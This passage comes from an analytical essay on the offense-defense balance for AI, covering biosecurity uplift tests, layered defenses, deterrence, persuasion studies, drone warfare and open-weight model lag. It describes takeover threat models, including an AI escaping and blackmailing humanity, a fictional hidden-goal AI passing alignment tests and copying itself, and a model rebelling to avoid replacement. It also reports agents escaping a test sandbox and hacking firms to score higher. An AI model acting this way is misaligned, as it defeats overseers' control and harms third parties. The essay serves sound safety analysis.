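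The evidence behind these decisions was mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists Anthropic tests in which Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 multiplied them by 1.70. In Anthropic's 2026 system card, or safety-test report, for Claude Mythos Preview, people with PhDs in biology scored 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

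Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the company's new model helps novices more than Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection ran a small trial in which people wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and states that the result is not statistically significant.

This kind of comparison measures only how much risk one release adds beyond what is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up over successive releases. If each of ten models raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the model before it, the final chance would be 2.6 times as high, even though no single company had raised it by much.

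### From test scores to risk

These numbers don't measure how likely an attack is. Treaties and laws prevent researchers from testing real bioweapons development, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of it. Reflection notes that its trial left out practical skill, troubleshooting and access to materials and equipment. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

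The studies measure how much AI multiplies success on a test, but not a person's real chance of success without AI. That starting chance matters because doubling it could mean going from one in a million to two in a million, or from 5% to 10%. The studies also don't measure how many people would try.

Experts in neighboring fields may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that these experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, whereas specialists would mostly work faster and get help with problems. A trial of novices could therefore find almost no effect even if AI had made a trained scientist much more dangerous.

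### Skill and materials as barriers

Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think attackers still need more than advice. They need equipment and government-regulated materials, and they have to carry out complicated procedures correctly. Suppose a project has four independent requirements and a novice has a 10% chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all four is one in 10,000. If AI made one of them certain, the project would still almost always fail, but its chance of success would be ten times as high, at one in 1,000.

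Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory work by themselves and their co-authors. Inexperience is also unreliable protection because people can overcome it with practice, and nobody can restore it afterward.

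ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that distinguishes lone attackers from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can mostly get around such limits, so other countries have to deter it. The analysts propose nine layers of defense to cover both.

### Controls on DNA orders and AI tools

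Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. This takes no advanced AI, but it protects people well only if nearly every supplier does it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in American rules on DNA screening, AI safety and risky research. Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked five worrying uses of Claude by scientists.

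The lists are also becoming less reliable. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that a fixed list can't keep up if AI makes new sequences easy to design. According to the paper, designing new organisms was far beyond the AI of its time but may be closer than it seems. Defenders could use better AI too, to judge a sequence by what it does instead of whether it's on a list.

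Controlling specialized AI tools for biology is harder, because many are already public. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the best tools had high potential for misuse and was fully open source, and the developers of those tools can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

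Governments could still limit access to the most sensitive data for future tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered access, in which the data most open to misuse would go mainly to legitimate scientists. But biology has advanced partly because researchers share data freely, so strict limits could also slow work on cures.

### Early detection, masks and clean air

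If an attack gets past these controls, the next defense is to detect it early. When infections double every week, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is a quarter of the size. AI can help look for unusual patterns in test results, but Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) point out in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI can also support more sophisticated weapons.

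A warning protects people only once someone acts on it. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments took strict measures only in March, a delay that better detection would not have shortened. If infections double every week, a six-week delay lets an outbreak grow 64-fold.

Masks and clean air work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading, as long as it spreads through the air. That removes much of the attacker's advantage in being able to choose among many pathogens. If each infected person would normally infect R others, and protective measures prevent a share p of those infections, the outbreak shrinks when

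R × (1 − p) < 1

With R equal to 3, defenders have to prevent just over two-thirds of infections. They can combine measures to achieve this. If clean air prevents 40% of infections and masks prevent half of the rest, together they prevent 70%, and each infected person infects 0.9 others on average.

Both defenses use existing technology, including filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, but they have practical limits. Hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020, and masks don't work if they fit badly or people won't wear them. Cleaning the air means installing equipment in many buildings. The owner of each building pays, but much of the benefit goes to visitors and the people they would have infected. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to invest too little in protections whose benefits are spread so widely.

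### The Covid-19 vaccine timeline

Vaccines are the clearest example of how little development time goes into design. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna, one of the first companies to develop a vaccine, settled on its design two days later.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Make the first doses and begin testing on people | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
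| Run early trials and prepare the large one | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Run the large trial and get emergency authorization | July 27 to December 18 | 144 |

The whole process took Moderna 342 days, and designing the vaccine took two of them. If an AI had designed the same vaccine instantly, it would have saved only those two days.

Manufacturing and delivering the vaccines took even longer. A year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In *The New Bioweapons*, Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024) treat the pandemic as a failure of defense and note that about three in four Americans had caught the virus by the end of 2022. Infection counts understate what the vaccines achieved, since they did much more to prevent deaths than infections. But the counts show how far a disease can spread even in a rich country that got vaccines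 early.

The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development, proposed it in 2021, and the leaders of the G7 countries backed it. Meeting that goal in 2020 would have saved about 240 days, nearly all of which would have had to come from trials and preparation.

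Even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. A COVID-19 vaccine ready 100 days after the virus's sequence was published would have arrived on April 20, 2020, when countries had already confirmed more than 2 million infections. Most people would still have had to wait for a dose, and until they got one they would have depended on the simpler defenses.

### Whether AI could shorten the slow steps

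The case for AI is that better design could also shorten the later steps of drug development. Many drugs fail in trials, and AI that rejected the weak ones beforehand would save the time spent testing them. A stronger effect is also easier to detect, so as a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. AI could also help plan trials, write applications to regulators and find faults in factories. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*, the biosecurity policy specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady discusses AI's potential to speed up vaccines and diagnostic tests.

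But some steps have a minimum length. Moderna's vaccine took two doses, four weeks apart. American regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half or more of the participants. Those two requirements take about 88 days, leaving 12 days of the 100-day target for everything else. More intelligence doesn't shorten these waits, so to meet the target, regulators would have to accept less follow-up time, or researchers would have to gather most of the evidence before the outbreak.

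Researchers can do much of that work in advance. They can test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that a new outbreak needs only a small change to a vaccine they have already tested. They can also develop drugs that work against many viruses, which governments can stockpile. AI around the level of human experts could speed up this research, which fits Carlsmith's view that such AI is most valuable if people use it early.

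Even if AI speeds up research, someone still has to pay for the results. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. A more capable AI could have produced the tuberculosis vaccine sooner, but that would not have made it more profitable.

Moulange also complains that researchers release AI tools meant to speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need them. He suggests giving defenders early access to the best models and measuring how much the models help them, using trials like those researchers already run with novices. Without such trials, nobody can say how much AI helps defenders in practice.

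The Course Correct argues that people worried about catastrophic risks put too much effort into speeding up defensive technology and too little into the political institutions that work with allies and investigate threats. It also argues that new defenses probably wouldn't do much to stop great powers from using these technologies against one another.

### How much AI the defenses require

Defenders in biology need very different levels of AI for different jobs. They can buy masks, clean the air and build spare factories without advanced AI. They may need AI that keeps pace with the attackers' to screen DNA orders for new threats and to develop drugs against previously unseen pathogens.

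Raising the safe capability ceiling adds little to the first group of defenses, because they are limited by money and political will. A country with no stockpiles or spare factories could have an excellent aligned AI and still wait months for its first doses. This is the best evidence so far that aligned AI of any strength may not be enough, at least until people build the physical defenses. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, since societies have hardly tried the defenses that work against many pathogens at once.

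It is reasonable to call biology offense-dominant today, when vaccines arrive late and most buildings have no special protection against airborne disease. It is much less certain that biology will stay that way. In the earlier example, clean air and masks reduced the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 0.9. At 0.9, 1,000 infections would lead to about 9,000 more before the outbreak died out, even without a vaccine.

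## Does one domain lost to attackers decide the outcome?

Defense in biology and cybersecurity may require very different levels of AI capability. The level defenders need overall depends on whether attackers have to win in several domains or only one. Suppose defenders need AI with a capability of 40 out of 100 in cybersecurity, 50 against drones and 80 in biology. If one defeat anywhere is fatal, the required capability is 80. If strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, it may be closer to the average, about 57. If AI is safe only up to a capability of 60, safe AI would be too weak in the first case and strong enough in the second.

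### The single domain theorem

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the entire defense fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. It calls this the "single domain theorem". In its example, an AI escapes its developers, gains control of a weapon of mass destruction and blackmails humanity. Excellent defenses in other domains wouldn't help unless one of them interrupted this sequence.

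The theorem is true by definition, because a domain that is sufficient for a takeover is one where a win decides the outcome. The open question is whether any such domain exists, and the theorem assumes that one does. Otto and SammyDMartin, who wrote the essay, think an extremely deadly bioweapon might qualify, but they say it is unclear how strong an AI's abilities in a single domain would have to be.

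They also estimate the balance in six domains, and call the estimates speculative.

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | Some of the main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Whether detection can keep up with new pathogens |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers, moderately | How far formal verification can scale, and how fast people adopt defenses |
| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Whether the truth tends to prevail |
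| Persuading individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | How fast defenders respond, and whether someone invents a new weapon |
| Economic competition | Uncertain | How much of the economy an AI needs before people lose control |

The table doesn't estimate how likely a win in each domain is to be decisive, and the theorem depends on that as much as on the balance:

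risk from a domain = chance that attackers win there × chance that the win is decisive

The domain where attackers are most likely to win isn't always the most dangerous one, because the danger also depends on how often a win leads to a takeover. If attackers had a 50% chance of winning in cybersecurity but only 2% of those wins led to a takeover, the risk of takeover would be 1%. If they had a 10% chance of winning in biology and half of those wins led to a takeover, it would be 5%.

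### How attackers choose a domain

Tyre points out that attackers can choose any method, while defenders have to respond to the one chosen. This adverse selection, as Tyre calls it, is a reason to expect attackers to find a favorable domain if there is one. The overall conflict then has the same balance as the attackers' best domain, even if defenders have the advantage in most others.

New technology gives attackers more chances to find a domain that strongly favors them. If each of six independent domains has a one-in-five chance of strongly favoring attackers, there is a 74% chance that at least one does. If three new generations of AI each reset those balances independently, the chance that at least one domain favors attackers at some point rises to 98%. The one-in-five figure is invented and real domains aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much someone has to believe to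 be confident that defenders will have and keep the advantage in every domain.

Strengthening one defense can also make another attack more attractive. The Course Correct gives an example with invented countries. Stateground has secret biological weapons but fears that the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland then builds a wall along its borders, which protects it from an invasion by Nationplace. The wall would also keep the disease from spreading back to Stateground, so Countryland is in more danger of a biological attack.

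The essay leaves open how best to combine several balances. One option is a geometric mean, which multiplies the balances and takes the appropriate root. Others are to give more weight to conflicts that would do more harm, or to call the whole system unsafe once any one balance is bad enough. The choice can reverse the conclusion. If five balances are 3 to 1 in favor of defense and a sixth is 50 to 1 in favor of attack, the geometric mean is about 1.3 to 1 in favor of defense. But an AI that could attack in any of the six domains would choose the one where attack has the advantage.

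Most attackers have fewer options than states or very capable AI. A ransomware gang that targets hospitals can't easily switch to biological attacks when hospitals improve their security. Adverse selection is therefore a smaller problem with ordinary criminals, and a weighted average may be a reasonable guide for them.

### Winning a battle without winning the war

Tyre's notes include a reader's objection that Russia did not easily defeat Ukraine, even though it could choose among many ways to attack. Tyre's argument seems to imply that it should have. The reader thought that few weapons strongly favor attackers, and that those few usually help in only one part of a war. German submarines, for example, did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost.

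Tyre was unsure, but suggested that attackers usually want to conquer a country rather than annihilate it. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine but hasn't used them. An AI that wanted to eliminate future rivals might not hold back. Tyre also suspected that people mostly remember fairly even conflicts, because very uneven ones end quickly or never start.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* quotes an argument that it is better to ask whether and how cyberattacks have shifted the overall balance between states. In a war, for example, breaking into an army's network matters mainly if it helps the attacker win elsewhere.

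Defenders can survive the loss of one domain if they have time to respond. For example, the Allies began escorting merchant ships in convoys, which made submarines much less effective. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will collapse to predictions that the world would run out of cheap oil and civilization would collapse. Oil prices rose, but civilization survived. By analogy, people will spend more on defense as attacks become more harmful. This response works against repeated, limited losses, but not against an attack that kills most people or destroys their ability to respond.

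### Layers that fail together

Defenders can also use several layers of protection, such as clean air and masks against a pathogen, so that any single failure matters less. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this approach as helpful for AI but unlikely to be enough by itself.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also recommends layers of defense, despite its theorem. It describes a fictional AI, LogiCore-7, which has a hidden goal, passes its developers' alignment tests and begins copying itself onto other systems. Separate monitoring tools detect unusual network traffic and computer use, and people isolate the AI before it can do much more. This example illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that such monitoring would work.

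Layers help as much as Lohn calculates only if they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide, which is no better than using one method alone.

Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. With four independent layers that each let through 10% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. If each layer still lets through 10% overall, but one attack in 100 exploits a blind spot that all four share, about one attack in 100 succeeds, a hundred times as many. Adding six more layers with the same blind spot would make almost no difference, but adding one layer without it would halve the number of successful attacks if that layer stopped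 just half of those that reached it.

Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritizing methods that fail in unusual ways, sometimes even over more reliable ones. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. For example, several might fail together if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, or if companies refused to make sacrifices for safety.

Using AI for every layer could create more shared blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, tests and protects. If similar models do all three jobs, the model that writes the software may introduce a flaw that the others can't detect. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Even with better AI, defenders could therefore get less protection from each additional layer than they expect.

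Layers of defense have to cover every dangerous route. If six domains each had four independent layers, each layer let through 10% of attacks, and attackers tried once in each domain, the total chance of a breach would be about 0.06%. If biology had only one such layer, the total would rise to about 10%. Nearly all of that risk would come from biology, so adding layers in the other five domains would hardly reduce it.

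### What nuclear weapons suggest

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the single-domain argument because attackers have had a clear advantage for decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American program to intercept Soviet missiles, cost a great deal and never produced a reliable defense.

A new shield would face the same problem. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a national missile defense system of the kind President Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors make up about 70% of the acquisition cost. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once. That is roughly $70 billion per target, and an attacker could build an eleventh missile for far less. A full-scale attack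 by a major power would overwhelm the system, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One reason, as Tyre noted, is that few can make them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states, which together had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. A bomb program also needs large facilities, which other countries can often detect.

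Deterrence restrains the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Jervis called this a triumph of deterrence, not offense, because an attacker can destroy its enemy but will be destroyed in return. He argued that this has much the same effect as a defensive advantage. Each side can protect itself without threatening the other's ability to retaliate, and doing so was fairly cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack.

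Attackers can have an overwhelming advantage in a domain without anyone gaining from an attack there. Defenders who rely on deterrence need forces that survive the first strike and a way to identify the attacker, but they don't need AI that can stop the weapon. The evidence for deterrence is limited, though, because it comes from a handful of states over about 80 years, and luck may have played a part.

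#### Who can be deterred

A simple calculation shows what deterrence requires. An attacker who cares only about its own gains and losses will hold back if

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from attacking

If an attacker values the gain from an attack at 10 and the loss from punishment at 100, the threat of punishment deters them only if the chance of punishment is above 10%. A state that launches a missile would almost certainly be identified. Someone who secretly releases a pathogen may expect only a 5% chance of punishment, so the same threat wouldn't stop them. Better methods of tracing attacks would help deter such a person, but not Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it.

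A misaligned AI might be hard to deter for other reasons. If it had copies in many places, losing one data center might reduce its payoff by only 5, less than the gain of 10, so even certain punishment wouldn't deter it. Herd argues that a superintelligent AI could build weapons and factories where its rivals can't see them, and attack once retaliation could no longer reach it. Retaliation might also harm the people around the AI more than the AI itself.

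Threats also fail against an AI with nothing to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model might rebel at the first chance of success if it knows its developers will soon replace it. An AI that expects to be shut down anyway may prefer a 5% chance of escape to none. Deterring it would require offering it something better than shutdown if it cooperates, as well as threatening something worse if it doesn't.

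Deterrence could still work on an AI system that depends on power stations and chip factories run by people, because it would lose a great deal in a war that destroyed them. But that protection weakens as robots take over the work, and nobody has tested it.

### Whether AI can talk its way past defenses

An AI that could persuade anyone of anything wouldn't need to break into their computers. The largest experiments so far found effects well short of that. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Models given the most effective instructions moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

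More powerful models weren't much more persuasive. Using ten times the computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while training a small open-weight model specifically for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger commercial model. Keeping the best AI away from attackers would therefore do little to limit persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

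An AI that changes more opinions doesn't necessarily change more behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 14,779 people, and in one of their two studies a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. The researchers paid people to take part, and they suspect that outside an experiment the main obstacle would be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

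A takeover might require an AI to mislead only a few people with access to important systems. A smaller experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues is closer to that situation. In realistic half-hour tasks, an AI trying to sabotage 108 participants' work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

Defenders can use persuasion too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect still present two months later. Other protections look weaker. Labels that identify AI-generated content haven't reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. But investigations of real influence campaigns have found little sign that people widely shared the AI-generated material.

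The experiments measured how well AI persuades people but not how hard it is to protect them, so they don't show the balance between offense and defense. A more useful experiment would give half the participants their own AI adviser and measure how much less they were persuaded.

### What the drone war shows

The war in Ukraine is better evidence, because both sides attack and defend with similar technology and neither can ignore what the other does. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* describes a significant shift in Ukraine's favor by 2026. In Defense One (2026), Ukrainian drone maker Serhii Kupriienko says Europe should be frightened by how quickly a middling military learned to strike precisely at long range. That suggests the cost of acquiring such weapons is falling, and many more groups could eventually afford them than could ever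 build a nuclear bomb.

The advantage in drones hasn't decided the war in Ukraine. Texty's *Ukraine has changed the math of the war* argues that Ukraine's gains aren't enough for it to win. Its air defenses still depended on foreign help, including $6 billion over 11 months from one program for buying American weapons. Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarizes an essay by The Economist's departing defense editor, who emphasizes how much sensors, satellites and drones now reveal on the battlefield. This makes surprise attacks harder to prepare, which may explain why the essay's title describes wars as easier to start but harder to win.

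The war also provides little evidence about fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI greatly helps with navigation and recognizing and tracking targets, but systems don't typically find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. An AI trying to use today's drones against humanity would still need many people to cooperate, or would first have to replace them.

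Analysts can estimate the balance between one type of drone and one type of defense in a particular month, but they can't assume it will last, since the advantage has already changed sides within one war. It may not carry over to other countries either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Iranian drones have challenged American and Gulf forces, but leaves open how deeply drones will change warfare.

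### Winning through the economy

A misaligned AI might also win slowly by making money, as Tyre suggested. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers putting aligned AI into important parts of the economy first, to leave hostile AI less room to grow. But it notes that law-abiding AI can't compete for stolen money or hacked computers, and that a hostile AI may not need much of the economy. If a takeover cost $1 billion, the AI would need less than 0.001% of the world's yearly output, so aligned AI could earn nearly all the rest without preventing the takeover.

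There is hardly any direct evidence about this domain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. This shows that AI can help someone get money out of a company. But the company could use AI to judge complaints more carefully, and the study doesn't measure what that would cost.

It's unclear what a balance between attack and defense would mean in economic competition, because selling a better product isn't an attack. An AI that plans to seize power may look just like a successful business until it has the resources it needs. Defenders would probably do better to watch what AI systems buy than how much they earn, because large orders for weapons, laboratories or computing power are much rarer than profits.

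## How much time defenders have and what they can do with it

Noticing that an AI has ordered laboratory equipment helps only if people still have time to act. Similarly, a new AI ability helps defenders only if they have time to use it. If they get the ability months before attackers do, they can spend those months fixing the weaknesses attackers would have exploited, so a long enough head start can make up for weaker AI.

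Garfinkel and Dafoe's way of counting software flaws gives an idea of how much a head start helps. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each month the attackers' AI finds 20% of those it hasn't found yet. One defender's AI finds only 10% a month but starts a year before the attackers. Another defender's AI finds 20% a month and starts on the same day as the attackers. Both defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. The table shows how many flaws the attackers could use on average.

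| Months after attackers start | Weaker AI with a year's start | Equal AI with no start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 |
| 5 | 11 | 22 |
| 12 | 7 | 6 |

The weaker AI has already removed 72 of the flaws when the attackers begin, which keeps its owner safer for about 11 months, until the better AI overtakes it. In this example, a head start makes up for having weaker AI just after attackers get a new tool, but a defender who never gets better AI loses that advantage.

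### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can run a private copy and remove its safeguards. The time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

Several groups measured this lag in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general ability and reports its more recent results in *Open-weight models*.

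| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
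| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

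It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests it is closing. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, performed significantly below the latest closed models. Four to eight months seems a reasonable range for planning.

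A model's price matters as well as its ability. According to AISI, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make about 12 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts may partly make up for a lower chance of success each time.

The lag protects people only from attackers who have to wait for an open-weight model. Some governments can build or steal better ones. Defenders may have no lead time against a leading company's own AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.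 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, so AI some months behind the frontier was still useful to a defender.

### Whether a defense arrives in time

A defense arrives before the attackers' tools do if the lag is longer than everything the defender has to finish first:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to build and install the defense

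In the earlier software example, writing and installing a patch takes 101 days. If the lag is four months (120 days) and the supplier gets the new AI at once, its customers are safe with 19 days to spare. If the supplier has to wait 60 days for access, its customers are protected 41 days too late. A seven-month lag (210 days) would leave 49 days to spare even with that wait.

Larger jobs take longer than the time defenders have. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment will finish 17 to 20 months after attackers get the AI. To be ready in time, it would have to start well before anyone built the first model with that ability.

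Developers can give defenders a little more time by delaying a model's release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the example, a delay of that length would cut the customers' exposure from 41 days to 27.

Publishing a fix can also leave defenders much less time, because attackers can use it to build an attack. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, and that it did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can no longer count on having months once a fix is public, so the safest course is to leave as little time as possible between publishing a fix and delivering it.

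### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should plan around this temporary lead. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but she doesn't think anyone can indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading.

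Her main reason is that each year's best model costs more to train than the last, but matching any particular older model gets cheaper. A rule about the most advanced AI therefore has to cover only the few companies with enormous computing clusters, while a rule about one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. If reaching that ability costs $100 million at first and the cost falls tenfold a year, it will cost $100,000 after three years, and inspectors will have to watch small businesses as well as giant companies.

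Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Even the real controls on nuclear weapons, which scarce uranium makes easier to enforce, took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

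Toner would instead use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Roughly,

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of new abilities a little, for example by keeping the newest models closed for a while. They can also improve forecasts so that defenders start work earlier. If experts foresee an ability six months before the first closed model has it, and open-weight models take another six months to gain it, defenders have a year to prepare.

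Much of what Toner would do in that year doesn't require AI. Her examples include teaching the operators of power and water systems about coming threats, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. If they are roughly right, a longer buffer lowers the capability that safe AI must reach, because people can do more of the work with ordinary tools.

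#### Why the buffer may be too short

Toner herself thinks this may not work. If AI advances very quickly, people may have to handle several new threats in a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises. She says she doesn't like our chances in that case. Even a single threat might arrive before operators could overhaul their systems.

The buffer can also disappear without warning. Someone may discover a technique that makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Nobody can recall the copies, so a defender who expected a six-month buffer would have none.

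Toner wrote about delaying open releases by a year or two, but the lags measured in 2026 are mostly four to eight months. That is enough time to make many software repairs, but not to build vaccine factories or replace a hospital's computers. For those slower projects, earlier forecasts would probably help more than another few weeks of secrecy.

Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to new weapons used by people, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A misaligned AI at the frontier might act before anyone else had a comparable model, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale.

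### What the law allows defenders to do

Attackers can use any computer they break into, pay for help with stolen money, and lie to the people they hire. An aligned AI generally can't do these things, because its owner has to obey the law and would be liable for the damage.

This matters most when defenders need access to other people's property. Suppose an AI finds that criminals have taken over computers at 10,000 small businesses. It could clean all the computers in an hour, but its owner has no right to enter them. The AI can send warnings, and if a fifth of the businesses still affected clean their computers each week, criminals will still control computers at about 4,100 businesses after four weeks.

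Governments can authorize defenders to act on other people's computers. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. A US court then allowed the FBI to remove malicious programs from hundreds of American computers without first asking their owners. The FBI announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. The operation covered only computers in the United States and didn't patch the software, so owners still had to do that. A defensive AI working for the police could be much faster, but it would still need a court's permission, and other countries' cooperation to act abroad.

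The threat may also come from an AI's owner. If the owner of an aligned AI wants it to gain power and the AI breaks no law while doing so, a law-abiding defender may have no grounds to stop it until very late.

Legislators could help defenders act in time by giving defensive AI wider powers, but an AI allowed to enter any computer it considers dangerous would itself threaten people's privacy and freedom. The more such an AI is allowed to do, the more reliably aligned it has to be.

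Working within the law also has advantages for defenders, who can buy computing power openly, ask companies for data, warn the public and call the police. These advantages help more when defenders have weeks to organize than when an attack is over in an hour.

### Matching the strategy to the balance

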